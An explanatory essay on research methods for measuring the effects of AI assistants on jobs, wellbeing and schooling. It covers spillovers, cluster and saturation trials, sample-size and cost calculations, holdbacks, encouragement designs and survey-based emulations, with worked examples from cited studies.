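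Suppose 100 people apply for ten identical office jobs. Employers always fill all ten, and applicants who have an assistant polish their letters are four times as likely to be hired as applicants without an assistant.

| Applicants with an assistant | Chance of a job with it | Chance of a job without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10% | |
| 25 | 23% | 6% | 17 points |
| 50 | 16% | 4% | 12 points |
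| 75 | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| 100 | 10% | | |

A trial that gave the assistant to a random half of the applicants would correctly report a gap of 12 points. But users gained only six of those points compared with a world without assistants, and the other six are what non-users lost. To show the difference, Y needs a second entry for the share of applicants who have an assistant:

Y(1, half) − Y(0, half) = 16 − 4 = 12 points

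Y(1, everyone) − Y(0, nobody) = 10 − 10 = 0 points

Once everyone has an assistant, nobody is more likely to find work than before, and some are paying for a subscription. Applicants still have a strong reason to keep using one, because the only applicant without an assistant would have about a 2.5% chance of finding work.

The example leaves out the time applicants save on writing letters, a gain that competition doesn't cancel. It also assumes that employers keep rewarding polished letters after everybody can produce them.

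### What employers can still learn from a letter

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a trial from June and July 2021, before ChatGPT. An online labour market randomly offered half of 480,948 new jobseekers a tool that flagged mistakes in their profiles and suggested clearer wording. Those with the tool were 8% more likely to find work (95% interval 3% to 13%). Employers rated their work as highly as that of hires without the tool, so clearer writing may have helped employers judge applicants.

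The trial can't show whether more people found work overall. If the two halves had competed only with each other, the same gap would appear if one half got 104 hires and the other 96, instead of 100 each, even though the total would still be 200. Van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this displacement, but they expect it to be small, partly because newcomers also compete with established workers. If the number of jobs is fixed, though, that competition only moves the loss to people outside the trial.

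Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects, launched a tool in April 2023 that writes an application letter with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications from before and after the launch. Only workers on certain paid plans had the tool, so they could use difference-in-differences, as the Danish study of chatbots and pay did. They estimated that access raised the chance that an employer contacted an applicant by about 5%, but this effect disappears if the two groups' chances were already changing at slightly different rates.

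The evidence that the tool affected people who didn't use it is stronger. Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact workers whose letters closely matched the job description. Afterwards, this link weakened by 52%, and by 36% even for letters written without the tool, though some of those workers may have used ChatGPT. Workers who still spent time tailoring their letters therefore got less credit for it. Employers also relied 22% more on workers' reputation scores when deciding whom to contact, which probably favours established workers over newcomers.

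In the five months after the launch, there was no visible change in wages or in the shares of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. This is roughly what we would expect from the example of the 100 applicants, although the gain to users is less certain than the rest.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from the same website and found that, before language models, a letter one standard deviation more tailored helped a worker as much as asking for $26 less. Employers had good reason to value tailored letters, because tailoring took effort and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, tailored letters no longer predicted who would complete the job.

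The researchers then simulated the earlier market with letters that reveal nothing. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, and workers' total gain from the market fell by 4% even though they no longer spent time on letters. Employers gained less than 1%.

These figures describe a fairly extreme case, because the simulated employers can't find a new way to judge applicants, such as a short test. The real employers that Cui and colleagues studied gave more weight to reputation, which may be why wages held up. First-time jobseekers have no reputation yet, so the simulation may be a better guide to what happens to them.

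An assistant that saves employers time can also waste jobseekers' time. In an experiment described in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), some employers were offered an AI-written first draft of a job post. They were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but no more people found work. The additional posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring. According to MIT Sloan, the posts that took employers the least time attracted more applicants. Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss to jobseekers, who wasted time on these posts, was six times the value of the time employers saved. Measuring only the employers' time would have made the tool look successful.

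### The price of a world without the product

The surveys of how much money people would accept to give up AI have a similar gap, because each person imagines quitting alone while everyone else keeps using it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, also asked about everyone quitting together. In 2023 they asked US college students who used TikTok or Instagram three questions about going without the app for four weeks.

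| What would happen | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| The student quits after the researchers have offered other participating students money to quit | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| All participating students at the university quit, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first answer suggests that TikTok benefits its users by $55, and the third that they would be better off without it. Both can be true. Suppose a world where nobody has TikTok counts as $0. The average user is then at −$24 with the app. Quitting alone would cost her another $55 and leave her at −$79, because her friends would still be using it:

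gain from not quitting alone = value of using it − value of being left out

$55 = −$24 − (−$79)

A student may sensibly keep TikTok to avoid being left out, and the usual method records her choice as a benefit of $55. Non-users said they would pay an average of $65 for other students to leave TikTok, which supports the idea that being left out makes people worse off.

Users disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. 46% of Instagram users and about 60% of TikTok users preferred that everyone quit. The average value for map apps stayed clearly positive on all three questions, so the way the researchers asked doesn't by itself produce a negative answer.

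The third answer is less reliable than the first. The researchers said they would carry out a mass break only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university. On average, 7% of undergraduates at these universities belonged to the survey panel, and the break never took place. Students thought the break was reasonably likely, putting the chance at about 45% for Instagram, but the researchers admit that their wording came close to deception.

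Many users also declined to take part, including 54% of those on Instagram. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57% of those who agreed to take part. The experiment therefore probably overestimates how many students feel trapped, though a sizeable minority of those who declined seem to feel trapped too.

In a later policy summary, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for non-users. People would then require a larger payment to quit, even if the product had not improved. The estimate that US users get $172 billion a year in benefits from AI has the same weakness. If Joan would require more money to give up AI partly because she fears losing customers to firms that use it to answer faster, the survey counts that extra money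 as a benefit.

### Parents who buy AI and would rather nobody had it

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues looked for a similar trap in AI in their working paper *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025). The main experiment asked 993 US parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month Claude subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. Parents gave a price for each of four cases, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in 100 actually received the subscription or a sum of money, depending on their answer.

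The average price rose by about $11, or more than 60%, between the 20% case and the 80% case. Parents who answer all four questions in a row may feel their answers should differ, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which 186 parents each saw only one case. These parents offered an average of $17.98 in the 20% case and $26.02 in the 80% case, a rise of 45%. The effect of other teenagers' use is still clear, but the 60% estimate may be too high.

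The researchers also told all the parents in the main experiment that AI helps with writing and language tasks, and told a random half that students in the Turkish school experiment had done worse once they lost access to GPT. To see whether this warning changed parents' beliefs, they asked all of them to guess the result of a different experiment, on undergraduates' critical thinking. The warned parents' guesses were 0.43 SD lower than the other parents', and on average they expected AI to do harm.

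Yet the warning had almost no effect on what parents would pay. It did raise the share who said they would prefer that no student could use AI, from 44% to 57%. Both results make sense if parents think that using AI is bad for students in the long run but that being the only student without it is worse.

A stronger warning, which added a summary of a policy report on the risks, did lower the average price parents offered, so they don't ignore evidence altogether. Even then, they offered more when more of their child's peers used AI.

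A higher price could also mean that AI becomes more useful when classmates have it, for instance because they can swap tips. To check whether parents were taking other families' choices as a sign of quality, the researchers told some parents that 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that 80% did. The higher figure didn't significantly change how good parents thought the product was or how many wanted a ban. In another follow-up, most parents said they wouldn't let their child use AI if other children didn't. These results favour fear of falling behind as the explanation. But among parents who wanted a ban and still let their own child use AI, only about 20% gave that fear as a reason, although it was the most common one.

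The experiments provide no evidence on whether AI leaves teenagers better or worse off. Parents named the prices, although the teenagers would have been the users, and nobody measured the teenagers' grades, skills or wellbeing. Parents only guessed at the effect on critical thinking. The researchers also didn't test whether students without AI fall behind classmates who have it. Answering the question about a ban cost parents nothing, whereas the students in the social media experiment had to say what they would pay. Parents also had to correctly answer a question about how the bidding worked before continuing, and only half did, so the results describe a selected group.

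### Benefits that reach other people

An assistant can also help people who don't have it, as Alibaba's customer service bot apparently did by leaving human workers more time for unusual problems. Such benefits can make a trial underestimate how useful the assistant is. Suppose Joan's assistant saves her three hours a week, and she shows Tom, who is in the control group, a template from it that saves him one hour a week. The difference between them is two hours, although the assistant has saved four in total.

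Researchers can look for this problem by tracing who works with whom. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) compares academics whose papers show signs of AI writing with those whose papers don't. Some of the comparison group may have learned from co-authors who used AI, so the researchers repeated their analysis without anyone who had worked with a future AI user before ChatGPT's release. This check is useful but can't detect help between colleagues who never publish together.

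Spillovers can also occur through a shared website. Fang and colleagues note that, in the experiments at a shopping platform, purchases by customers with AI could move products up the search results that other customers see. They think this is unlikely to matter much, because most of the experiments were short and the AI worked in the background, except for the chatbot that answered questions before a purchase.

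### Randomizing groups and varying the share

The simplest remedy is to randomize whole groups, such as schools, teams or towns, in a design called a cluster-randomized trial. If everyone in a school gets the assistant, students can share it with their classmates without giving the control group access. The Turkish experiment randomized whole classes, and Contractor and Reyes classify it as a cluster-randomized trial.

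The drawback is that a trial has far fewer groups than people. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of AI in creative teamwork, had 450 students but only 150 teams of three, 30 in each of five conditions. The researchers calculated that a difference between two conditions had to be at least about 0.74 SD for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the 450 students had worked alone, with 90 in each condition, the same calculation would give about 0.42 SD. Most of the wellbeing effects described earlier are much smaller than either.

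The group also has to be large enough to contain the spillover. Giving an assistant to whole schools captures competition for marks within each school, but not competition for university places if students from every school apply to the same universities.

Randomizing groups measures the total effect of giving everyone the assistant, but it doesn't separate the benefit to users from the effect on others. To separate the two, researchers can use a randomized saturation design (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026, *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*). They first randomly choose what share of each group gets the assistant, then randomly choose which people within the group get it.

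Suppose 30 towns each have 100 applicants and ten jobs, as in the earlier example. Researchers give the assistant to none of the applicants in ten towns, half of them in another ten, and all of them in the last ten. They can then make three comparisons.

| Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with and without the assistant, in towns where half have it | 16% − 4% = +12 points | Advantage of users over non-users |
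| Applicants without it, in towns where half have it and where nobody does | 4% − 10% = −6 points | Effect on non-users |
| All applicants, in towns where everyone has it and where nobody does | 10% − 10% = 0 points | Effect on the whole town |

Real results would be noisier, and a gap like the −6 points could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues develop tests for this. Researchers first assume that other people's assistants had no effect on anyone, so applicants without one would have had the same results whatever share of their town was treated. They then randomly reassign the shares to towns many times on a computer and count how often this produces a gap as large as the real one.

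The Chinese hospital trial used a simple version of this design. Before offering any patients a chatbot, the researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups. Half of one group's patients got a link to the chatbot, and none of the other group's patients did. *Directional AI Advice* reports that patients without the link had similar prescriptions and tests in both groups. So there is no sign that seeing patients with the chatbot changed how doctors treated patients without it.

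That result may not hold when more patients use a chatbot. Most patients ignored the link, so only about one in twelve of the first group's patients consulted the hospital's chatbot. The researchers limit their conclusion to this level of use.

Researchers could also vary the share of people who give up assistants. At some colleges they could pay nobody to stop, at others half the users, and at the rest every willing user. They could then measure loneliness and exam results among all the students, including those who had never used an assistant. At the colleges where nearly everyone stopped, researchers could measure the effects of a shared break, which students in the social media experiment were only able to imagine.

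Some markets can't be divided into separate groups of competitors. Freelancer.com draws applicants from all over the world, so treating whole towns would leave most of each applicant's rivals untreated. For markets like this, researchers can compare periods before and after a tool arrives, as Cui and colleagues did, or model the whole market, as Galdin and Silbert did. Both methods require assumptions that random assignment would make unnecessary.

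## What trials cost and what cheaper methods can show

A trial that treats whole towns or colleges would be expensive. Even a trial that assigns individuals can need thousands of people if the effect is small, as most of the wellbeing effects described so far have been.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial has n people in each of two groups and measures the outcome once, at the end. In SD units, the standard error of the difference between the groups, which is how far chance typically moves it, is √(2/n). Researchers usually call an estimate significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such an estimate, known as 80% power, the true effect d has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all:

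d = 2.80 × √(2/n), so n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.3 SD takes about 175 people per group. Detecting an effect a third of that size, 0.1 SD, takes about 1,570 per group, or about nine times as many.

Zhao and colleagues planned their trial of a two-week break from ChatGPT to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. They expected a fifth of the participants to drop out, so they recruited 625 to end up with 500. The rule requires only 350 finishers for an effect of that size, but the effect on loneliness turned out to be 0.10 SD.

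Everyone in the trial could earn $22.25 for completing the surveys. With the bonuses for staying off AI, the most a person could earn was $102.25 in the 14-day group and $27.96 in the one-day group. These payments give an upper limit on what participants cost:

306 × $102.25 + 319 × $27.96 ≈ $40,200

The actual payments to participants were lower, because some people dropped out or lost their bonus. Staff, software and recruitment would be additional costs. The table extends the calculation to other plans with equal groups and the same dropout. None of these totals comes from the paper.

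| Plan | People who must finish | People to recruit | Maximum payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 0.3 SD with one final survey | 350 | 438 | $29,000 |
| Detect 0.1 SD with one final survey | 3,140 | 3,925 | $256,000 |
| Detect 0.1 SD with the trial's repeated surveys | about 800 | about 1,000 | $65,000 |

The last row is much cheaper because the repeated surveys make the estimate more precise. If loneliness before and after the break correlates at r, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², which is 0.36 when r is 0.8. Averaging several surveys also removes some day-to-day noise. The p-value of 0.028 implies the loneliness estimate had a standard error of about 0.045 SD. With one final survey and no adjustment, the researchers would have needed nearly 1,000 people per group to get an estimate that precise.

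Even so, the trial was a little small for the effect it found. At that precision, only estimates of about 0.09 SD or more are significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, a trial like this would find a significant reduction in loneliness about one time in five, and each of those significant estimates would be too large by at least three quarters. This is another reason to repeat the trial with more people.

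Recruitment, as well as money, limits a trial's size. The team screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to enrol 625, and at that rate a trial with 3,925 participants would have to screen about 50,000.

Making the groups unequal would cut the payments by about 9%. Each person in the 14-day group costs nearly four times as much as a person in the one-day group, so the cheapest design has about 1.9 people taking the short break for every one taking the long break. The Facebook and Instagram experiments offered $150 for the long break and $25 for the short one. For those amounts, the same formula gives a ratio of 2.4 to one, close to the 73:27 split the researchers used.

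### Why unused assistants are expensive

People who ignore their assignment shrink the intention-to-treat effect, so a trial needs more participants to detect it. If the assistant helps only those who use it, and the share of people using it differs by c between the groups, the required sample grows by a factor of 1/c². The table applies this formula to trials described earlier.

| Trial | Difference in use between groups | Sample needed, relative to full compliance |
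|---|---|---|
| Break from ChatGPT | about 81 points | 1.5 times |
| Business problem in Argentina | about 70 points | 2 times |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot licences | about 36 points | 8 times |
| Hospital chatbot in Sichuan | about 17 points | 35 times |

The first row is pessimistic because someone who opened ChatGPT once in two weeks still took most of a break. The last row shows why that hospital needed thousands of visits to learn anything from a link that most patients ignored. Paying participants to comply can cost less than recruiting more of them, but the results then describe people under unusual pressure to comply.

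### Delay, ethics and access

Results take time as well as money. The ChatGPT trial took about six months from its first participants to publication. A year of follow-up would have produced results about assistants that most users had stopped using. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published their customer service study in a journal about five years after the assistant came into use.

Some findings go out of date faster than others. The number of wrong answers an assistant gives can change with the next model. But if people are lonelier because they ask an assistant for a recipe instead of ringing a relative, a more accurate model won't help and might make them lonelier. Researchers could repeat a small part of a trial with each new model to see which results still hold.

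Withholding an assistant also raises an ethical question. Withholding one is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps, which medical researchers call equipoise. In the Mexican trial of a mental health app, women in the comparison group had to wait six months for the app but were then given it. When there aren't enough licences for everyone, a lottery is at least as fair as letting managers choose.

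Taking an assistant away from someone who depends on it, such as a blind user who has it read letters, is harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who agreed to stop using theirs for a fixed sum, and Stanford's ethics board approved the trial. Requiring consent makes such a trial acceptable, but it excludes the people who would lose most. But giving everyone an untested assistant exposes them all to any harm it does, and without a comparison group that harm may go unnoticed.

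Outside researchers also depend on the companies for some experiments and data. Zhao and colleagues could block ChatGPT with a browser extension, but only OpenAI can switch off one feature for a random group of users or see how everyone uses the product. Companies that share data usually keep control of it. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design analyses of Claude conversations. The groups tested them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final versions. Anthropic then ran each analysis on about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

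Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* points out that the researchers never received the transcripts. This protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from rereading conversations they suspect the system misclassified. The pilot also left out business customers. Sharing more conversations wouldn't show whether Joan's knee got better.

### Withholding a feature from a random few

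A company can withhold a new feature, such as memory of past conversations, from a small random group of users for several months. This design, called a holdback, costs almost nothing per person if the company already records the outcome. When the comparison group of remaining users is very large, the holdback group needs only about 7.85/d² people, where d is the effect in standard deviations (SD). This is half the usual number per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes 785 people, and detecting 0.01 SD takes 78,500. A company with 100 million users could detect the smaller effect by withholding the feature from fewer than one user in a thousand.

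A holdback relies on the people in it going without the feature. If they switch to a rival that has it, the company is comparing its own feature with the rival's. A holdback also relies on one user's access to the feature not affecting other users, which may not be true of a tool that colleagues share.

A holdback compares two versions of the assistant, so it doesn't show how users would do with no assistant. To measure the effect of the whole product, the company could randomly put some new customers on a waiting list, but many of them would sign up for another assistant.

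The company's records also cover only what people do inside the product. The company could send both groups a short question about loneliness or life satisfaction, but few people answer such messages. If 2% reply, as in METR's survey of technical workers, the company would have to withhold the feature from about 39,000 people to get 785 answers from the holdback. The feature may also change who replies.

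Averages over all users can hide a large effect on a few of them. According to MIT Media Lab's *openai mit research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, only a small group makes heavy emotional use of ChatGPT, so effects on them may not show up in overall trends. Suppose one user in 50 belongs to such a group, and a new voice makes these users lonelier by 0.5 SD but affects no one else. The average effect is then 0.01 SD, and the holdback needs 78,500 people who answer the loneliness question. If the company identified these users before assigning the feature, 63 in each group would be enough. But the company would have to examine people's most private conversations to identify them, and outside researchers usually can't do that.

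### Encouraging use

Researchers can leave the assistant open to everyone and randomly encourage some people to use it, perhaps with a reminder, a free lesson or a discount. Nobody has to go without, so this avoids most of the ethical problem. The effect of use then comes from the same division as for the Copilot licences and the Chinese hospital's chatbot:

effect of encouragement on the outcome ÷ effect of encouragement on the share who use the assistant

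Suppose reminders raise the share of office managers who use an assistant from 40% to 50%, and the reminded group averages 0.2 more free hours a week than the group that got no reminders. If the reminders work only by changing who uses the assistant, the extra 10% of managers who used it must have gained an average of 2 hours a week.

The calculation relies on two assumptions besides random assignment. The encouragement must not put anyone off using the assistant, and it must affect the outcome only through use. A discount breaks the second assumption if saving money itself makes people happier. A message like "save time this week" might prompt someone to cancel a meeting without opening the assistant. Researchers can reduce this problem by sending the control group an equally cheerful message about something else.

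An encouragement trial costs little per person but needs many people. If using the assistant changes wellbeing by 0.1 SD and the reminder leads a tenth of the people who get it to start using the assistant, average wellbeing in the two groups differs by only 0.01 SD. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 157,000 people per group. An email provider could run a trial that large, but a university team probably couldn't.

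The estimate also describes only people whose behaviour a reminder can change. It leaves out committed users, who would use the assistant anyway, and people who would not use it even if reminded. It is the right estimate for a school that plans to send reminders, but a school considering a ban on assistants needs to know how they affect committed users.

### A natural experiment with household browsing

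Researchers sometimes look for accidental differences that made some people more likely to use an assistant. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) used browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. The households had let Comscore, a media measurement company, track them in return for benefits such as free software.

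A language model listed the five main activities on each website and judged which ones ChatGPT could do or help with. The researchers then calculated the share of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to sites where at least four of the five activities qualified. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet met that threshold, while Facebook and Netflix had no qualifying activities. Households with a higher share had more to gain from ChatGPT. By December 2024, a share one standard deviation higher had raised a household's chance of having tried ChatGPT by 2.5 percentage points. The researchers treated differences in this share as if they were random encouragement to use ChatGPT.

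Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised the time a household spent on leisure sites by about 150 log points, which makes it roughly 4.5 times as long. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, didn't change. They conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks faster and left people with more leisure.

The estimate is large enough to call for caution. By late 2024, about 16% of households had ever used ChatGPT, and it took up 0.4% of all browsing time. If the households that used it browsed as much as the others, it accounted for about 2.5% of their time online. So little use seems unlikely to have more than quadrupled their leisure browsing.

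The calculation also magnifies small errors. Households one standard deviation apart in their 2021 browsing habits differed in adoption by only 2.5 percentage points, so the researchers in effect divide the difference in leisure browsing by 0.025, which multiplies it by 40. An effect of 150 log points therefore comes from a difference of about 4% in leisure browsing between these households, and anything else that could produce that 4% could explain the whole result.

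A family with a teenager might have spent a lot of time on homework sites in 2021 and so scored high on that year's measure. By 2024 the teenager might be looking for jobs in the morning and watching Twitch, a video site, in the evening, which would raise the family's time on leisure sites with or without ChatGPT. The researchers compare households of similar income and age in the same region and adjust for broad browsing habits. This helps, but it can't account for every change in a family's life.

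The conclusion about saved time also needs support from outside the data. Time on productive sites didn't fall, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else, such as television, sleep, phone use or time on sites like YouTube, which the researchers classed as mixed. The records don't show how much people got done, so the paper's estimate that households became 76% to 176% more efficient at productive tasks comes from a model of how people divide their time.

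More leisure browsing isn't always a gain, either. Facebook was the leisure site where people spent the most time in 2021, and people who left it for six weeks before the 2020 election felt slightly better.

### Short-term proxies for long-term outcomes

Researchers who can't wait a year for an outcome can measure a proxy, an earlier result that usually predicts it. This may also save money, because fewer people drop out of a short trial. A proxy works if the assistant affects the long-term outcome only through the proxy, and if the proxy predicts that outcome equally well with and without the assistant.

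The Turkish school experiment shows how the second condition can fail. Suppose that before AI, students who scored 10 points higher in practice also scored 8 points higher in the exam. Access to GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 points, so a school relying on the old pattern would have predicted an exam gain of 11 points. Instead, students did 5.4 points worse. Practice scores had predicted exam scores because students had to work out the answers themselves, and with GPT Base they no longer had to.

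Usage is an equally risky proxy, because women in the Mexican trial kept most of their gains after they stopped opening the app. Early measurements can also miss effects that appear later, such as the changes in feelings of competence and autonomy in the ChatGPT trial.

One long trial can show which early measures are worth using. If the number of evenings people spend with friends in the first month predicts the effect on loneliness a year later, researchers could use the one-month measure to test the next model. They would have to repeat the long trial from time to time, because a new model might affect people in ways the old one didn't.

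### Surveys linked to usage logs

A company can ask its users how they are doing and compare the answers with records of what they did. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It asked about their life satisfaction, how capable they felt, how well they knew their own minds, and their relationships.

Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, reports almost no correlation between any of the four wellbeing measures and the time people spent on the Claude.ai website, the number of days they used it or the number of conversations they had. People who spent more time on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, were slightly more satisfied with life and felt slightly more capable. Higher incomes could explain this, because people who earn more may be both more able to pay for the agent and happier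 with their lives.

Logs are better than asking people how much they use an assistant, but these logs cover only Claude. Someone who uses Claude for five minutes a day and ChatGPT for two hours would count as a light user. Errors like this pull correlations towards zero. Even a true correlation of zero wouldn't show that Claude has no effect. If Claude helps people but those who are struggling use it more, the two patterns could cancel out.

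People who used AI deliberately, meaning they felt they chose when to use it and could control how much they used it, tended to report higher wellbeing. Deliberate use had a correlation of 0.36 with knowing one's own mind, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with feeling capable and 0.17 with life satisfaction. The last two correlations weakened when Anthropic adjusted for some people's tendency to rate themselves highly on everything. The strongest may partly reflect similar questions, since people who say they rely on their own judgement when they make decisions will naturally say that using AI was their own decision. Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the study can't establish whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both.

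Over the six months, the average score for feeling capable fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. The other three measures did not change significantly. Among people aged 18 to 24, the score for feeling capable fell by 0.27 points, and 25% described a skill that had got worse, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over.

The study didn't include people who don't use Claude, so it can't show whether Claude caused the fall. Huxiu mentions another possible cause, that many young people start a course or a new job in September and may feel less capable for a while. Changes in how much people used Claude didn't explain the fall. Anthropic could have used difference-in-differences, as the Danish study of chatbots and pay did, if it had collected answers from non-users of the same age. The study also didn't test participants' skills, so a person who felt less capable in September may have been just as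 good at the job.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, reports criticism from outside researchers. Only 28% of the people surveyed in March answered again. Anthropic also wrote its own questions instead of using established questionnaires, so its results are hard to compare with those of the trials, most of which used standard scales.

Anthropic's study also found no change in how people rated their relationships. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ChatGPT trial, because the people in Anthropic's study had Claude in both March and September. If using Claude had already reduced their time with other people before March, their ratings could have stayed the same afterwards. In interviews, 7% said they now turned to AI for help they would once have asked a person for. In the ChatGPT trial, a similar share of answers, 7.7%, described turning to people instead of AI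 for help during the break.

Linked surveys are more useful when they include an experiment. Europa Press reports that Anthropic is working on a feature that lets people tell Claude how they want to interact with it and have it remember. If the company gave the feature to a random half of its users first and sent both halves the same questionnaire, it would learn whether helping people use AI more deliberately improves their wellbeing.

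### Analysing a survey as if it were a trial

Researchers can also use existing surveys. In a target trial emulation, they describe the trial they would like to run, including who could join, what each group would do and when the outcome would be measured. They then look for people in the data who happened to follow each group's plan, and give some of them more weight so that the groups resemble each other at the start.

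*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a survey of US adults between June 2024 and January 2025. Of 19,099 initial respondents, 15% used generative AI several times a week or more. The researchers compared them with people who used it less, measuring depression with a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. At follow-up, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower (95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher), so the study found no clear effect.

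Perlis and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to increase depression in most US adults. If the method's assumptions hold, the interval makes a large average effect unlikely. But if scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points, a rise of 0.59 points is about 0.1 SD, as large as the effect on loneliness in the ChatGPT trial. The study can't rule out harm on that scale, or larger harm to a small group, as the researchers acknowledge.

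The main assumption is that the survey recorded every difference between the groups that matters. Someone who has just started a demanding job may use AI more and also sleep badly, which would make AI look like the cause of the bad sleep unless the survey asked about the job. Only 3,109 people, or 16%, answered the follow-up. If people who became depressed were less likely to answer, and this was especially true of frequent AI users, the comparison would make AI look safer than it is.

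The survey could also miss harm that happened before it began. In a trial, people start using the assistant when the trial begins, but many of the survey's frequent users had probably started months earlier. If AI had already made some of them more depressed, their first questionnaire would reflect the harm, and a study that looks for further change would not detect it. Anyone who had felt worse and given up AI before the survey would count as an infrequent user.

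A simpler comparison can give a different result. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study from January 2026 in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. Both results could be accurate, because people who are already depressed may turn to AI more often. The emulated trial handles this better because it accounts for how depressed people were at the start.

Researchers can test an emulation by applying it to a question that a randomized trial has already answered. For example, they could survey ChatGPT users for several months, find people who happened to stop for two weeks, and compare their loneliness with that of similar people who kept using it. An estimate far from the 0.10 SD reduction that Zhao and colleagues found would suggest that the method is missing something important. When researchers ran a similar check in the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the estimates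 without random assignment sometimes had the wrong sign.
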